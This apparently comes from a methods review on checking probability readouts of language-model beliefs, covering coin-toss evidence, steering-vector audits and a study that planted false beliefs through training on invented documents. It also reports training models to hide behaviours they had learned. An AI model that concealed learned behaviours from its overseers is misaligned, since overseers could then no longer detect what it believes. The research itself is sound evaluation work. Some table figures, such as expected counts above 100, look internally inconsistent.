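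The researchers gave models the same 64 tosses either as a written-out record or as a summary of the counts. These are equivalent evidence, so both should have a weight of 64. They also asked for the prediction in two equivalent ways, as the expected number of heads in the next hundred tosses and as the probability of heads on the next toss:

| Model | Expected count, record | Expected count, summary | Next toss, record | Next toss, summary |
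|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 24 | 128 | 53 | 42 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 38 | 151 | 28 | 107 |
| Qwen3-235B | 34 | 100 | 28 | 32 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 20 | 9 | 27 | 25 |

The weights depended on the form of the evidence and on the question, and they were no closer to 64 in larger models. In a more direct comparison, Li and colleagues picked records and summaries for which a model's estimates differed by at most 0.02, then added the same 16 tosses to both. In five of six models, one estimate moved 1.6 to 2.5 times as far as the other.

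They suggest that these models don't keep a running count of their evidence and instead re-estimate the answer from the text each time. Tests in which the models reasoned before answering provide some support for this. When three of the models first wrote out the counts, the record and the summary both had weights between 58 and 67, and the answers followed the written total even when the model had miscounted.

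Coin tosses are an artificial subject, and most of the readings came from models answering without reasoning. The problem may be smaller in the newest commercial systems. Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Opus 5.5 gave both the summary and the record a weight near 64, but GPT-6 Sol gave the summary only 0.55 to 0.73 times the weight it gave the record.

Weight matters especially for steering. In two models with 8 billion parameters, a vector applied once, at the end of a record, changed the prediction as much as a real difference in the evidence did. After 16 new tosses, at most 12% of the vector's effect remained in one model and 24% in the other, compared with 42% and 43% for real records. The effect stayed intact when a neutral passage about a town library replaced the tosses, so the new evidence caused the loss. In Qwen3.8-27B, a similar vector kept 40% of its effect, more than the 29% for a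 real record. A researcher who looked only at the prediction straight after steering could not have known which of these results to expect.

### An audit of a published readout

Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-training Interventions, Ex Post Facto*, checked their readout unusually thoroughly. They trained models on invented documents to give the models a false belief. The usual method is to train the finished chat model directly. Their alternative, grafting, is to train the base model and add the resulting change in weights to the chat model. They wanted to know which method does less damage to a model's ability to tell real things from invented ones.

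The test covered real entities such as Marie Curie, fictional ones such as Sherlock Holmes, and names invented for it, such as Orrenhaus Labs. A typical prompt asks whether the entity is real or fictional and starts the reply with "It is". The readout renormalises the probabilities over the two possible completions.

Testing a readout's wording on questions with known answers takes little effort. Nutter and colleagues tested 15 wordings this way on the original models and kept the seven that separated real entities from the others by more than 50 percentage points. One rejected wording, "In truth, Orrenhaus Labs is", with "real" and "not real" as the completions, did not separate them at all.

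Answer mass was still very low for the surviving wordings. The median was below 0.05 for four of the seven on Qwen3-14B and five of the seven on Llama-3.3-70B, far below the thresholds other researchers use. The models would usually have written something other than either completion.

The researchers therefore sampled eight replies per prompt for 125 entities and had another model, Claude Haiku 4.5, judge whether each reply treated the entity as real. The table shows average belief, in per cent, that the entities are real:

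| Model and training method | Fictional, readout | Fictional, sampled | Made-up, readout | Made-up, sampled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, direct | 52.8 | 30.3 | 60.1 | 58.2 |
| Qwen3-14B, grafted | 28.6 | 8.1 | 22.8 | 10.5 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, direct | 44.8 | 17.6 | 71.3 | 65.0 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, grafted | 13.7 | 2.0 | 27.5 | 5.2 |

The readout and sampling both show less damage from grafting in all four comparisons, so the study's main conclusion still holds. But the readout overstated belief in fictional entities by 12 to 27 points. The two measurements also differed on the size of grafting's advantage, which for fictional entities on Llama was 31 points by the readout and 16 by sampling.

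The two measurements had a correlation of 0.974 across 72 combinations of model, training stage, method and type of entity. This suggests that they rank the combinations similarly, but the correlation would be just as high if every reading were 20 points too large.

Low answer mass may not be the only cause of the overstatement. The readout scores each completion by its average probability per token, as in the length adjustment discussed earlier, and counts the full stop as a token. A two-token completion's score is therefore the square root of its probability. If "real." has a probability of 0.01 and "fictional." 0.09, ordinary rescaling gives 10% for real, but rescaling the square roots, 0.1 and 0.3, gives 25%. The adjustment pulls every score towards 50%, which partly fits the results. In Qwen, real entities scored about 91% on the readout and 98% by sampling, while the made-up entities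 already near 50% hardly moved. The adjustment can't explain everything, since the 65.0% in the table rose to 71.3% instead of falling. The researchers also sampled at a temperature of 0.8, which tends to make sampled answers more one-sided.

Sampling also had problems, because the main analysis dropped replies that the judge labelled unclear. For made-up entities on Llama, 32% of replies after direct training received a clear verdict, compared with 71% after grafting. Counting each unclear reply as half a yes reduces grafting's advantage from 60 points to 25 but never reverses it.

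Probes also showed that grafting does less damage than direct training, but they differed from the readout on which beliefs changed most. On Qwen, the readout showed belief in made-up entities rising, whereas the probes mostly showed belief in real entities falling, from 76% to 67% after grafting and to 60% after direct training. Since all three methods showed less damage from grafting, a researcher could report that with some confidence, but their results differed on how strongly the damaged models believe in Orrenhaus Labs.

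### Models with a planted belief

Researchers can also test a readout by using the same technique to give a model a belief, since they then know roughly what a good readout should find. Nutter and colleagues trained models on documents about an invented company, Nexus Research, and its assistant PRISM-4. In Qwen3-14B, the readout for these entities rose from 17% to 94% with direct training and to 97% with grafting. Sampled answers went from 0% to 98% with both methods.

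A good test also includes control questions on which the readout should not change. In the directly trained Qwen model, the readout for made-up names that never appeared in the documents rose from 6% to 60%, about 70% of the rise for the planted entities. Without the controls, a researcher might conclude that the readout had detected one specific belief. The sampled answers changed by a similar amount, so the readout was accurate for these names, and the training had taught the model more than the researchers intended.

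Planted beliefs are hard to keep fixed through further training. The researchers also trained the models to hide the behaviours they had learned from the documents. After one version of this training, the grafted Qwen model's readout for the planted entities fell from 97% to 34%, and its sampled answers fell from 98% to 51%. The model may have lost the belief, or it may have learned not to express it. We can't tell which, so we don't know what the correct readout would be and can't use the model to test the readout after this training.

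Evidence in the prompt can plant a belief without any training, and it is easier to control. In the coin experiments, Li and colleagues knew exactly what an ideal observer would predict from each record of tosses, and they compared two readouts of the model's belief. One was the probability the model gave to heads as the next outcome in the sequence, and the other was its answer when asked for the expected number of heads in a hundred tosses.

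A readout that passes a planted-belief test may still fail when the belief is planted or the question is asked in a different way. When Llama-3.1-8B was given a record of 64 coin tosses, a 10-point rise in the share of heads raised the next-outcome readout by 7.4 points and the expected-count readout by only 0.2. When the prompt stated the coin's rate instead, the expected-count readout followed the stated rate, but the next-outcome readout did not respond to it. Each readout therefore failed to detect a belief that the other detected. The way of asking also mattered for Qwen3-8B, whose expected-count answers hardly followed the record at first but followed it almost perfectly once the model had counted the heads in its output.

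### A steering vector under audit

To illustrate the checks, suppose a steering vector raises the probability of "Yes" on some question from 0.40 to 0.70. The prompt lists "A. Yes" and then "B. No", and the readout uses the probabilities of the two letters. The answer mass is 0.97 both before and after steering, so in both cases the model is very likely to write one of the letters next.

The researcher first swaps the labels but leaves "Yes" at the top of the list, so only its letter changes. The researcher then asks a question with no content, which offers a choice between two nonsense words labelled A and B. Finally, the researcher asks the original question without letters, samples 400 full replies with the vector and 400 without it, and counts the "yes" answers.

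| Measurement | Before steering | After steering | Expected if the judgement had moved to 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes, labelled A | 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Yes, labelled B | 0.40 | 0.16 | 0.70 |
| Letter A, nonsense options | 0.50 | 0.78 | 0.50 |
| Share of sampled replies saying yes | 0.40 | 0.41 | about 0.70 |

The log-odds of yes rose by 1.25 when yes was A and fell by 1.25 when it was B. As in the earlier label swaps, we can split this change into a part that depends on the answer, (1.25 − 1.25)/2 = 0, and a part that depends on the letter, (1.25 + 1.25)/2 = 1.25. The vector therefore promotes the letter A, multiplying its odds by 3.5 whatever A means. The same factor raises the probability from 0.50 to 0.78 on the nonsense question, which had no content for the model to judge.

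With 400 sampled replies in each condition, the 95% interval for the change runs from about −6 to +8 percentage points. This excludes the 30-point rise that the readout showed, but not a small effect on the model's answers. Removing the letters from the prompt was important because, if the sampled replies had also been a choice between A and B, the vector would probably have raised the share of A there too. The researcher would then have mistaken the same error for confirmation.

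Many real vectors will give mixed results. Suppose the swapped reading had fallen only from 0.40 to 0.30, a change of −0.44 in log-odds. The part of the shift that follows the answer would then be (1.25 − 0.44)/2, or about 0.41, which moves yes from 0.40 to 0.50. The researcher could report a 10-point rise instead of the original 30, provided the two effects add on the log-odds scale and the sampled replies show a similar rise.

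A vector that passes these checks still needs the wrong-task controls described earlier. A researcher who wants to claim that the change would last should also test it with new evidence, as in the coin experiments.

### Which checks to run first

The table orders the checks roughly by how much compute each would need in a study with 200 questions. A reading is one probability from a single run of the model, and a reply is a full sampled answer, which takes far more compute.

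| Check | Approximate extra cost | Claim it helps to support |
|---|---|---|
| Answer mass | None | None alone, but a low value calls for written answers |
| Content-free questions | A few dozen readings | Change |
| Swapped labels | 200 readings | Ranking and change |
| Random and wrong-task vectors | 400 readings | Change caused by this vector in particular |
| Four rewordings | 800 readings | Ranking |
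| New evidence | 800 readings or more | Change that lasts |
| Sampled answers, 40 on each of 50 questions | 2,000 replies per condition | All three, with level meaning the share of answers |
| Decisions in 15 other formats | 3,000 replies | Ranking, and level if stated thresholds match |
| Planted beliefs | Training, unless the evidence is in the prompt | Whether the readout can detect a known change |

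If only the ranking matters, the researcher can average the readings over both labellings and several wordings, then check that the order roughly matches the written answers on the 50 sampled questions. Distortions that keep the order intact don't affect a ranking, so Nutter and colleagues could defend their main comparison even though several of their absolute figures were far too high.

A claim that an intervention changed the model's judgement is sound only if any distortion in the readout is the same before and after the intervention. Often it isn't, so the researcher has to repeat the checks with the intervention in place. To report the size of the change as well as its direction, the researcher also has to show that the model's written answers move by a similar amount.

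The absolute level of a readout is the hardest property to test, partly because it can mean two things. If "70%" means that the model would answer yes in 70% of its replies, sampled answers are the right comparison. Forty replies per question give a poor estimate for any one question, with a standard error of about 8 points, but the sampling error in the average over 50 questions is only about 1 point, which is small enough to reveal a readout that is 20 points too high on average.

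If "70%" is meant as the probability that the statement is true, the readout needs calibration on other questions with known answers. *Identification and Honest Recovery from Semantic Observation Kernels* (Dixon, 2026) gives the example of a medical triage system. One prompt gives "urgent review" a probability of 0.38 and "immediate escalation" 0.17. Another gives them 0.20 and 0.35. The two probabilities add up to 0.55 for an urgent case under either prompt, so the total is stable under rewording. But the correct probability given the patient's evidence is 0.60, and only reference cases can show how to convert 0.55 to 0.60. Dixon also treats any probability that the model's interface doesn't return as missing information, so an incomplete reading gives a range of possible values instead of a single number.

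Calibration of this kind can make a readout useful without making it a measure of the model's judgement. If a model consistently overestimates the probability of rare diseases, a good correction might lower a readout of 40% to 10%. The corrected figure is a better estimate of the patient's chance of having the disease, but 40% may better describe what the model judged.
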